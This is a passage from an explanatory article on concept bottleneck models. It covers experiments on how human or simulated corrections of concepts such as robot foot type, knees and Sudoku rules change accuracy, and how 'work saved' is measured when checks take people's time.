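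The models' ranking changed again when the concept list was incomplete. In another test, 40% of the robots had a type of foot that was missing from the list. After every listed concept was corrected to its true value, the standard bottleneck reached 85.7% accuracy, below both the concept embedding model (87.6%) and the ordinary network. Its accuracy was 92% for robots whose foot type was listed but only 77% for the others, because nobody could correct the missing concept.

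The researchers also tested concept labels produced by another AI model. Entering the true values lowered the standard bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, little better than guessing between two types. To find out why, they replaced each score with the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though this corrected nothing. As in the example of the hidden tail, the models had been relying on details in the scores that any correction would erase.

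Choosing a model by its accuracy before human correction can be a mistake. One concept was whether a robot had knees, which the model detected no better than chance. When the researchers forced the model to ignore knees, its accuracy before correction rose, but correcting every concept then added only one or two percentage points instead of about eight. After correction, the model that still used knees was more accurate.

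The gain from corrections also depends on which mistakes the corrector makes. A language model and the simulated expert were each right about roughly 80% of the concepts, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model made most of its mistakes on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

A simulated expert always gives an answer and never gets bored, so these results don't show how well people and models perform together. The sparrow experiment tested this with human participants. The model was equally accurate whatever the participants saw, but they did somewhat better when they could see and edit its concepts than when they saw only its answers. Many of them never made an edit, which a test with a simulated expert would not reveal.

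### The person's time

Correcting concepts takes time, and a more accurate result may not be worth the extra checking. Skirzyński and colleagues accounted for this in their Sudoku task by measuring work saved, which they defined as the share of boards the model decides minus the share of concepts a person checks.

On Sudoku, the readable representation greatly improved performance. At a target of 99% accuracy, a standard bottleneck could decide 79.8% of the boards without human checking, compared with only 2.6% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck's 27 concepts cover all the rules of Sudoku, and splitting the task into small checks probably made it easier to learn.

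The results were less favourable when the researchers blurred the boards. The probabilistic model in the table represents each concept as a range of possible values.

| Blurred boards | No checks | Up to 3 concepts | Up to all 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, boards decided | 58.8% | 70.6% | 88.5% |
| Standard bottleneck, work saved | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Probabilistic model, boards decided | 39.6% | 46.5% | 66.3% |
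| Probabilistic model, work saved | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |

For the standard bottleneck, making more than three checks per board let the model decide many more boards but saved no more work. For the probabilistic model, the extra checks appeared to take more work than they saved, though results varied widely between runs.

These figures are calculated as if every check took the same time and 27 checks took as long as inspecting a whole board. A doctor may need a glance to confirm one feature of an X-ray but several minutes to judge another. The researchers' measure can weight each concept by how long it takes to check, but someone would first have to time people doing the checks.
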